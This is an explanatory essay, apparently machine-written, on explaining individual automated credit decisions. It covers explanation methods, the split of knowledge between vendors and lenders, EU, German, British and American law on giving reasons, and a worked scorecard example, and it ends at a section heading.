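# Explaining individual automated decisions, and whether the organisations that use them can answer for them

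## What it means to explain one automated decision, and who has to do it

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that rests mainly on a computer system's output. Banks decide on loans this way, employers on job applications and public agencies on benefits. Explaining one such decision means saying why this person got this outcome, which is narrower than describing the system in general and often harder. Computer scientists have built methods for tracing an output back to the information that went in. Lawyers and philosophers ask what an organisation owes the people it decides about. In practice, the deploying organisation, meaning the one that uses the system to make decisions, has often bought it from another company, the vendor, and may know little about how it works.

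Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the duty to give reasons still applies when software takes over a bureaucracy's work. Lenders, employers and admissions offices rarely left such decisions to one person's judgement. They used written rules, set procedures and chances to correct a mistake, partly because individual judgement is hard to inspect and prone to error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore reject the reply, sometimes made to demands for explanation, that human decision-makers are opaque too. They add that software tends to diffuse responsibility, since the decision seems to come from no one.

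The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences (quoted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). Explaining and justifying are two obligations in this definition, and an organisation can meet one while failing the other.

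### From features to a refusal

A lender's model uses a formula to turn facts about a person, called features, such as income, existing debts and past repayments, into a number. Developers usually produce the formula by giving a learning algorithm the records of past borrowers, marked with who repaid, and the algorithm searches for the formula that best predicts repayment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from software that applies rules an institution had already written, and from software that imitates the past judgements of its staff. Somebody chose each rule in a written policy and may be able to explain why. With a learned formula, people chose the target (repayment) and the list of features, but the algorithm set the weight of each feature from the data, and the only reason for a particular weight is that it improved the predictions.

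The formula outputs a score. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes an ideal score that works like a lookup table, giving for each combination of features the share of people with those features for whom the outcome occurred. Real models only approximate this, because no lender has enough past borrowers to fill every cell.

Suppose a lender buys a model from a vendor to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. An applicant fills in a form, and a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records) supplies her file. The model uses the form and the file to estimate her probability of repayment at 0.70. The lender requires 0.80, so it refuses her.

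The 0.70 means that, of 100 people with her features, the model predicts about 70 will repay. Most of the people the lender turns away at this score would therefore have repaid their loans. The refusal does not establish that she would default, and if she later repaid one loan elsewhere, that would not show that the score was wrong.

The 0.80 is the threshold, the minimum score for approving a loan, and it depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default. At repayment probability *p*, it expects to make 1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.80. It would expect to lose 500 on a loan to this applicant. If a default cost only 2,000, the break-even point would fall to about 0.67, and she would get her loan with the same score.

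Real lenders differ in this way. FICO (2023), the American credit-scoring company, tells consumers in its *FAQs About FICO Scores in the U.S.* that each lender has its own process and policies for reviewing an application. A FICO booklet gives the example of one car lender that offers lower interest rates above a score of 680 and another that uses 720. The vendor's model produced the 0.70 and the lender chose the 0.80, so an explanation of the score alone leaves out the lender's part in the decision.

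### What the applicant might ask

"Why did you refuse me?" can mean several things. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The questions a refused applicant is likely to ask involve more than one of these types.

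- Which data did you use? She needs a list of the inputs and where each came from. The lender can give it without understanding the model at all, and she can check it against what she knows about herself.
- What weighed most? The usual answer is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The shares only make sense by comparison with a reference applicant, a real or average case, because "your debts cost you 0.06" invites the reply "compared with whose?"
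- What would have changed the result? This calls for a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the outcome to change. Whoever produces it needs both the threshold and the ability to run the model on altered inputs. The lender may have only the threshold, and the vendor only the model.
- Was it right? No list of inputs or weights answers this. She is asking for reasons that would make the refusal acceptable.
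- Who can reverse it? She needs to know which team to contact, what a reviewer will take into account and how long it will take. The ICO files this under responsibility.

The ICO also separates process explanations, which show that an organisation designed and governed its system properly, from outcome explanations, which clarify one result. A lender could send the applicant a process explanation with pages on validation and bias testing, and she would still not know why she got 0.70.

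### One output or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a model's output for one person, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across everyone it scores. The two can differ. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), Górski describes a model that puts half its weight on income overall, although credit history decides a particular application. Telling that applicant that income matters most would describe the model accurately but mislead her about what decided her application.

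It also matters whether an explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate method. An interpretable model is simple enough that a trained person can follow how it reaches each output. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A large neural network performs millions of multiplications for a single prediction, too many for a person to follow. Developers then use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

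Separate methods raise a worry about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the output. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, points out that the popular attribution methods are a kind of model on top of the model, so they may be poorly suited to justifying high-stakes decisions. He rates counterfactuals higher for this purpose because they reflect the model's raw predictions. He also warns against taking the categories too seriously. For example, multiplying each feature in a linear model by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which people normally class as a post-hoc method.

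The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. This can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An opaque model reached 0.917 and an interpretable one 0.900. The researchers then built a predictor from only the opaque model's post-hoc explanations. It reached 0.895, so the explanations carried nearly as much information about the task as the interpretable model did. This is decent evidence that post-hoc explanations are informative, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the model. The researchers accept that the dispute also depends on things their score does not measure, such as whether people can contest a decision.

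When a lender buys its model from a vendor, the contract may matter more than whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. The vendor can keep a ten-line formula secret as easily as a neural network, and then only the vendor can interpret the formula.

### Causes and reasons

All these methods identify, with varying success, which inputs caused the model to produce 0.70. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification, by contrast, as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. A court judgment, for example, sets out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. Górski observes that nobody expects the judge to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered.

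A decision can be explained without being justified, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the applicant's postcode lowered her score. A letter admitting this would faithfully explain the refusal but would not, on its own, justify it. A letter citing the lender's sensible rules about debt might justify the refusal while concealing that the postcode produced it. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter relay a similar warning that post-hoc methods can mislead people by attributing a decision to a more acceptable feature than the real one. Giving adequate reasons does not make a decision correct either, and Brandes takes from administrative law the principle that these are separate issues.

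Authors use the word "justification" for different things. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, mean the case for using the model at all. That case covers the whole population of applicants and rests on the model's track record and on fairness and legitimacy. Experts provide it, and the public receives their assurances. For Górski, a justification supports a single outcome. It consists of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that a consumer or a supervisor can follow. Muralidharan and Savulescu use a related term, "algorithmic justifiability", for an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

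A lender that runs a well-validated model on a wrong income figure could satisfy Huang and Grote and still fail Górski's test. Górski's narrower sense is the useful one for someone who has been refused a loan, because it requires reasons why the decision was right under the organisation's own rules and the law.

### Recourse and contestation

How a loan applicant can use an explanation depends on whether she wants recourse or contestation. Recourse is what a person can change to get a different decision in future. Contestation is challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for its reversal. Huang and Grote distinguish the two by time, then show that they differ in other ways too. Advice on recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts that the model treated her properly and wants to know what to do next. Contestation is adversarial, because the applicant suspects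 an error and the lender may prefer that she not find one. The burden of detecting the error falls on her, whereas developers and lenders carry the burden of showing that the model as a whole is reliable.

Suppose a credit bureau's file on a loan applicant lists a missed payment that belongs to somebody else. A local explanation might accurately show that the missed payment weighed most in the lender's decision. Recourse advice based on that explanation would be for her to pay everything on time for two years and apply again. Contestation would mean correcting the file and having the lender decide again now. Good recourse advice can therefore lead someone not to make a valid complaint.

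Recourse and contestation also require different facts. She needs to know about features she can change, such as her debts, to seek recourse, but the most useful feature for contesting the decision is often one that she cannot change and that the lender should not have used, such as her race.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that research and regulation have concentrated on explaining decisions and neglected the means of challenging them. If a lender tells an applicant that she scored 0.70 against a threshold of 0.80, she understands the refusal in a sense, but she cannot verify the score, try other inputs or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart proposes letting people test the system with modified inputs to see whether the outcome changes, without showing them how the model works. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant needs only enough information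 to show a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review. Proof that would overturn the decision can come later.

### Who knows what

The loan example has at least seven parties, and what each of them typically knows explains a good deal about why answers go missing.

| Party | Part in the example | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Built the model that gave 0.70 | Training data, formula, test results | The lender's policies; whether the applicant's details are true |
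| Data supplier (the credit bureau) | Supplied her borrowing record | What the file contains and who reported it | How the model uses the file |
| Deploying organisation (the lender) | Set the 0.80 and refused her | Its lending rules, her application, how its own past loans turned out | Training data, weights, often the formula |
| Staff reviewer | Looks at her case if she complains | The file, the score, perhaps a list of main factors | Whether the score is correct |
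| Applicant | Received the refusal | Her own circumstances | Nearly everything else |
| Regulator | Can investigate the lender | The documents it asks for | Problems that no complaint or audit brings up |
| Board | Answers for the lender as a whole | Summaries and assurances from managers | Individual cases and the model's workings |

Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy and some from ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks stays with individual members of the supply chain, most likely because of confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. In hiring, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds that employers are legally liable for discriminatory screening but often lack access to the training data, weights or architecture they would need to evaluate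 the vendor's algorithm. The vendor, in turn, may lack reliable demographic data about applicants.

Explaining a decision is harder when it depends on distant suppliers, because organisations see little of the supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and her colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also uses. The lender can question its vendor but may never learn who sold the vendor its training data. People within an organisation can also be unaware of what its own systems do. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on engineering with machine learning, mentions hiring managers who did not know that their company's screening tool was discarding applicants.

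The organisation responsible for a system may know less about it than others in this chain. The same chapter notes that a carmaker is responsible for a car it delivers with defective tyres, and that whoever builds third-party components into a product is usually responsible for the whole product. The ICO takes a similar position in *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance that it is currently reviewing. An organisation that buys a system keeps the primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation, and has to understand how the system works. Its senior management has overall responsibility, though the ICO expects senior managers to rely on assurances from the product manager, who may in turn depend on the vendor.

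The vendor often supplies the explanation too. FICO lists the factors behind a score in order of their effect, so a lender that buys the score can also get the main reasons for it from FICO. Górski compares a bank in this position to a court that hears an expert witness. Judges seldom depart from the expert's opinion, but they cannot simply write in their judgment that an expert decided the case.

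The central question is whether the lender can answer the applicant from its own knowledge or can only repeat what the vendor tells it. The lender can account for the threshold, the lending rules and the details on her form, but the 0.70 and the reasons for it are harder to explain. It has some chance of noticing when the vendor's explanation is wrong if it can rerun the model on corrected or altered inputs and compare the model's scores with how past loans turned out. If it receives only a number and a list of factors, it has almost no chance of noticing, however clear its letter to her is.

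## European and British rules and rulings on what must be explained

The broadest European duty to explain an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. The duty falls on the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how it processes someone's personal data. A lender that runs a model on its applicants is a controller, and so is a credit bureau that calculates scores from its own files.

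Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing, normally within a month.

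### The dispute over a right to explanation

Neither article contains the word "explanation". As Górski notes, the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, a paragraph of its preamble. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rights by themselves. Some scholars therefore argued that the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed. Others argued for a full right to explanation, largely because nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

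On the limited view, a lender could send every loan applicant the same letter, listing income, debts and past repayments as the factors its model uses. On the fuller view, it would have to tell an applicant how her own income, debts and repayments led to her result of 0.70.

Judges and regulators did not agree either. An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weights, which apply across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wanted companies to disclose the reasons for the particular result as well. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, endorsed guidelines that focus on procedure: which categories of data the controller uses and why, how it builds a profile from them, and how it uses the profile in the decision. A company could cover most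 of that in a standard letter. In several cases that Górski cites, claimants asked for source code or formulas, and the courts concluded that a person does not need enough information to recalculate her score.

### When a score is itself the decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 caused a separate problem whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had decided. SCHUFA could argue that it had made no decision, and the bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated. On these arguments, neither owed the customer information under Article 15(1)(h).

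A bank refused a woman a loan after consulting the credit bureau SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her score, it told her the figure and outlined the method but kept the weights secret. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise she could not get the information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which generally does not have it.

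The judges thus took it as normal that the organisation refusing a customer cannot explain the score it used. They placed the duty to explain on the bureau, which already knew how it produced the score, rather than ordering the bank to find out. The ruling also brought scoring under the general prohibition in Article 22, so a bureau whose customers rely heavily on its scores now needs one of the exceptions to operate lawfully.

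### A phone contract for ten euros a month

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the remaining question of what the bureau must tell people. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer went to court, and a final judgment established that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to give adequate reasons why it could not. When the customer tried to enforce the judgment, the court responsible did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

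The court held that a controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that makes clear to the person which of her data it used and how, so that she can understand and challenge the decision. This comes close to settling the old dispute in favour of a right to explanation. The standard letter about income, debts and repayments would probably no longer be enough, because it does not tell her how the controller used her own data.

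The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account that does not reflect how the controller produced the result would fall short. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that post-hoc methods only approximate a complex model, with no guarantee of accuracy, and that a right to explanation is therefore feasible only where the model is interpretable. If he is right, some companies cannot meet the Court's standard with the models they have. The Court did not rule out any type of model or explanation method.

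A company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over the algorithm, because the algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. If the lender gave its refused applicant the complete formula of a logistic regression, she could in principle reproduce the 0.70, but she might not be able to tell whether her debts or her repayment record had hurt her more. A company also cannot meet its duty by sending so much technical material that the recipient gives up.

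The Court suggested, but did not require, a counterfactual explanation. It said that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. On its own, Dun & Bradstreet could explain only how such a change would have affected her score, because the phone operator set the threshold.

LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, applied the suggestion in April 2025. It ordered a credit bureau to state, for each item of data, what the claimant's score would have been without it, and awarded her €3,000 in damages. The order requires much more than a list of main factors, but the bureau can comply without revealing its formula. It would still have to decide what to substitute for each missing item, and that choice can change the answer.

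Companies often refuse to explain scores because they consider the method a trade secret. Under C-203/22, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets, whether its own or a third party's, or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A lender therefore cannot refuse to explain a score simply because the model belongs to its vendor. It must be able to submit the vendor's information to the authority or court, so it needs to have obtained that information from the vendor.

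### The German judgments of October 2026

When German courts applied these rulings, a rejected customer had to prove that the bank had drawn strongly on her score, although she had no access to the bank's files. OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, put the whole burden of proof on her. It declined to make the bureau supply the missing facts because, it said, the bureau knew no more than she did about how the bank decided. On this approach the customer lost because the bureau knew how the score was produced, but only the bank knew how it was used.

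On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four SCHUFA cases with almost identical reasoning. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the leading case, I ZR 227/25. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had given its customers about him in the previous twelve months. Each score had a rating level, a probability that he would meet his obligations, and marks between "++" and "–" for types of data such as past payment problems. The probabilities for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the difference in its letter. The man sued for an explanation, lost on this point in Chemnitz and partly won on appeal in Dresden. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most strongly influenced his score and to explain the score's informative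 value, but not to reveal the algorithm.

SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases. The Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) also reports, sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. The claimants therefore do not yet have their explanations, and Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) notes that how much detail SCHUFA must provide is still undecided.

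The Dresden judges were wrong to consider it irrelevant whether the score had actually affected the man. The Federal Court agreed that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA's procedure is fully automated, but held that the score must also significantly affect the person. It does so only if another company relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculates its "base score" purely for people's own information and never passes it on. If the Dresden court finds this is true, nobody can demand an explanation of the base score under Article 15(1)(h).

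The Federal Court held that the Nuremberg court had been too strict about proof, as had five other appeal courts it named. A claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an adverse decision about a contract followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges did not accept banks' statutory duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves as a rebuttal, because the duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. The presumption puts the burden on the party better placed to find out how the score was used. SCHUFA has contracts with the banks and can ask them, whereas a rejected customer has little leverage over SCHUFA or the bank.

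The judges also held that SCHUFA cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a business secret, as Rijo (2026) reports from the written reasons in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court protected SCHUFA's score formula, although the formula itself remains protected in practice. Following C-203/22, the court held that SCHUFA does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step in the calculation. Once a score has proved decisive, however, SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at the mark for each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same bank. The 2023 letters did not meet this standard.

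According to the Federal Court, the GDPR right does not cover information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is. A customer can use Article 15(1)(h) to learn how SCHUFA arrived at a score of 20%, but not to find out whether that score is a reliable forecast. The court also found the phrases "most strongly" and "informative value" in the Dresden order too vague to enforce, and the claimants may now reword their requests.

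Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but criticises the requirement of harm. In her view, it turns the right of access from a means of controlling one's own data into a way of limiting damage afterwards, because people can examine the weighting only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Her objection has force, since someone who learns before applying that an old debt counts heavily can check whether the entry is correct. But the judges had a basis in the text, because Article 15(1)(h) is tied to decisions under Article 22, which must have significant effects. Everyone also keeps the ordinary right to see the data a bureau holds about them, even if they have never been turned down.

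### Credit: a duty on the scorer and another on the lender

Six months before these judgments, the German parliament passed a law that goes further than they do. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), adopted in April and in force since 20 November 2026, added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act. It authorises scoring as an exception to Article 22, subject to conditions. Whoever calculates a score may not use a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, or information about payments into and out of bank accounts. According to Rijo, SCHUFA's data included date of birth and sex in 2023.

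On request, the producer of a score must also disclose:

- the personal data and criteria it used;
- how it weighted the categories and individual criteria that most strongly influence the score;
- the informative value of the particular score;
- the scores it produced and who received them.

It must keep the necessary information for a year. The law does not require a refusal first, which meets much of Hubrig's objection for German scores. The law also gives people a right to learn a score's informative value, which the Federal Court could not find in the GDPR. But it contains the same two phrases that the judges later found too vague for a court order, so bureaus and claimants may well argue about them again.

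SCHUFA has replaced its scoring system with one that uses twelve published criteria. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind the old system's six industry scores. A bureau can explain twelve criteria far more easily, so one way to comply is to simplify the model enough to describe it in an ordinary letter. SCHUFA dates its move towards transparency to 2022, before the first European ruling, so the court rulings may not be the only reason for the change.

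The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), an EU law on loans to consumers, places a duty on the lender rather than the company that makes the credit score. EU countries had to write it into national law by 20 November 2025, as the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) records, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

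Górski points out that the threshold is much lower than in the GDPR, because the processing only has to be "involved". It need not be the sole basis of the decision, and the lender need not have drawn strongly on a score, so the rule still applies when an employee signs off each refusal. He finds the content of the right less clear, since the directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects". He argues for a broad reading that requires the lender to justify the refusal as well as explain the model. The right to a review gives this reading some support, because a reviewer has to consider whether the refusal was right. However, no court has adopted it in the cases discussed here, and the Federal Court's refusal to include a model's scientific soundness in the GDPR right suggests a narrower reading.

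### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

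Article 86 of the AI Act goes beyond the GDPR in two respects. It applies even when a person takes the final decision, as long as that decision is based on the system's output. The "main elements of the decision" that the deployer must explain also include its own contribution. If an employer bought software to rank job applicants, had a recruiter look at the top twenty and rejected everyone else, it would have to explain the ranking, the cut-off at twenty and whatever the recruiter took into account.

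Górski argues that Article 86 nevertheless does not cover credit scoring, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where EU law does not otherwise provide the right, and Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so Article 86 may still apply where other laws do not. For example, a phone contract like the one in the Austrian case may not count as consumer credit. If an employee took a real part in refusing it and did not rely strongly on the score, the GDPR right would not apply either, and the customer could try to rely on Article 86.

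The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. A cautious deployer would prepare now and treat 2 December 2027 as the latest date.

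### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles generally allow organisations to make significant decisions solely by automated means, whereas the EU version prohibits this by default. The limits are tighter when the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant, solely automated decisions and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Article 15 still gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

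In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. A clerk who approves every refusal without looking at the case would not be enough. Whoever judges this also has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not settle whether a bureau's score can itself be the decision. British judges may take C-634/21 and C-203/22 into account but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after the end of 2020.

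The ICO's position is that an organisation that buys a system from a third party keeps the primary responsibility for explaining it to customers, and should make sure in advance that it can. This differs in emphasis from C-634/21, where the European judges accepted that a bank usually cannot explain a credit bureau's score and looked to the bureau for an explanation instead. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions is not a statutory code, so a lender that disregards it breaks the law only if it also breaches the data protection rules.

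### Who owes the explanation when two companies are involved

The rules attach the duty to different companies and start from different events.

| Rule | Who must explain | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller that took the decision, which can be the bureau that calculated the score | A solely automated decision with significant effects |
| German Federal Data Protection Act, section 37a(4) | The producer of the score | A request from the person scored |
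| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A creditworthiness check that involves automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deploying organisation | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system, if no other EU right covers it |
| British GDPR, Articles 15 and 22C | The controller that took the decision | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |

If the lender buys a finished score from a bureau and refuses everyone below a threshold, the bureau must explain the score, and the lender must explain its assessment of the applicant's creditworthiness, including how the score affected her application. She may need both explanations, because the bureau knows the weights and the lender knows the threshold. She would probably find it most useful to be told, in one sentence, what would have had to be different for her to get the loan, but neither company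 has an express duty to combine the explanations in this way.

Applicants have more trouble working out how a decision was made when the company has several sources of credit information. In an Austrian case published on gesetzefinden.at (2026), a mail-order company could consult either its own group's credit bureau or an outside one, and could automatically refuse payment by instalments after a bad result from either. A refused customer first has to find out which bureau to ask.

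If the lender instead buys a model and runs it on its own applicants, as in the example of the 0.70, it is normally the only controller. A vendor that only supplies the software does not decide why or how the lender processes applicants' data, so it owes the applicant nothing under the GDPR. Because there is no bureau to take over the duty under C-634/21, the lender must itself explain a formula that it did not write and may never have seen.

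The AI Act is meant to ease this, because Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. But the 2026 amendments postponed this obligation, and lenders' vendors do not have to meet it until 2 December 2027. Lenders have had to explain their automated credit assessments to consumers since 20 November 2026. In the year between those dates, a lender can get from its vendor only the information that its contract entitles it to or that the vendor is willing to give.

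## American rules on giving reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to tell refused applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, well before most lenders used learned models. The duty comes from a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress hoped that having to give reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where they fell short or spot a mistake.

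The duty covers every refusal of credit, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. An American applicant therefore never has to argue about whether the decision was "solely automated", as a European applicant may. She is entitled to less information, though, because the lender must give her its reasons but does not have to explain how its model works.

### What the lender has to send

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must either include its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter saying only that she scored 0.70 against a threshold of 0.80 would break the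 rule.

The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Each reason must describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.

An applicant refused credit might receive a letter, called an adverse action notice, that lists "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" as the reasons. Both phrases come from a sample form attached to Regulation B. Many lenders copy this form, which is a checklist of about two dozen reasons.

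If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The lender must still give its own reasons for refusing her, because the key factors behind a bureau's score do not count as those reasons.

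### How a score becomes a reason

Vendors usually supply a score with reason codes, short standard phrases that each stand for a factor. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose them. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

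Suppose the applicant's repayment probability of 0.70 comes from a scorecard, which awards points for each feature and adds them up. Her total of 446 points corresponds to 0.70, and she needs 500, which corresponds to 0.80.

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 125 | 5 | 150 | 30 |
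| Existing debts | 90 | 125 | 35 | 110 | 20 |
| Repayment record | 130 | 150 | 20 | 155 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 106 | 102 | none | 120 | 14 |
| Total | 446 | 502 | | 535 | |

A lender that lists two reasons would cite her debts and repayment record under the first comparison, and her income and repayment record under the second. Both letters are lawful, and the model, her data and the refusal are the same in each. The reasons differ because the lender, or more often the vendor, chose a different reference applicant, and the notice would not tell her which one.

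A scorecard gives each feature its own points, so the vendor can calculate each feature's share of the score exactly. A neural network has no such points, so the vendor has to estimate those shares with a post-hoc method before it can pick reason codes.

### Accurate reasons that do not help

Suppose the lender used the first comparison and listed her debts first. She pays them down until she scores as many points for debts as the average person just above the pass mark. Her total rises to 481, still 19 points short, and the lender refuses her again. The first letter was accurate, but it did not state how large the shortfall was or that fixing one problem would not be enough.

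The commentary even allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. Such a reason hardly helps someone who wants to know what to change.

The notices work better for people who suspect an error. An applicant who has never missed a payment will be surprised to see "delinquent credit obligations" given as the reason for her refusal. The letter also lists the bureau she can ask for her file, where she can find the missed payment that belongs to somebody else. But this works only for errors in a file, because neither the notice nor the file will show that the model gave too much weight to a correct entry.

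### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

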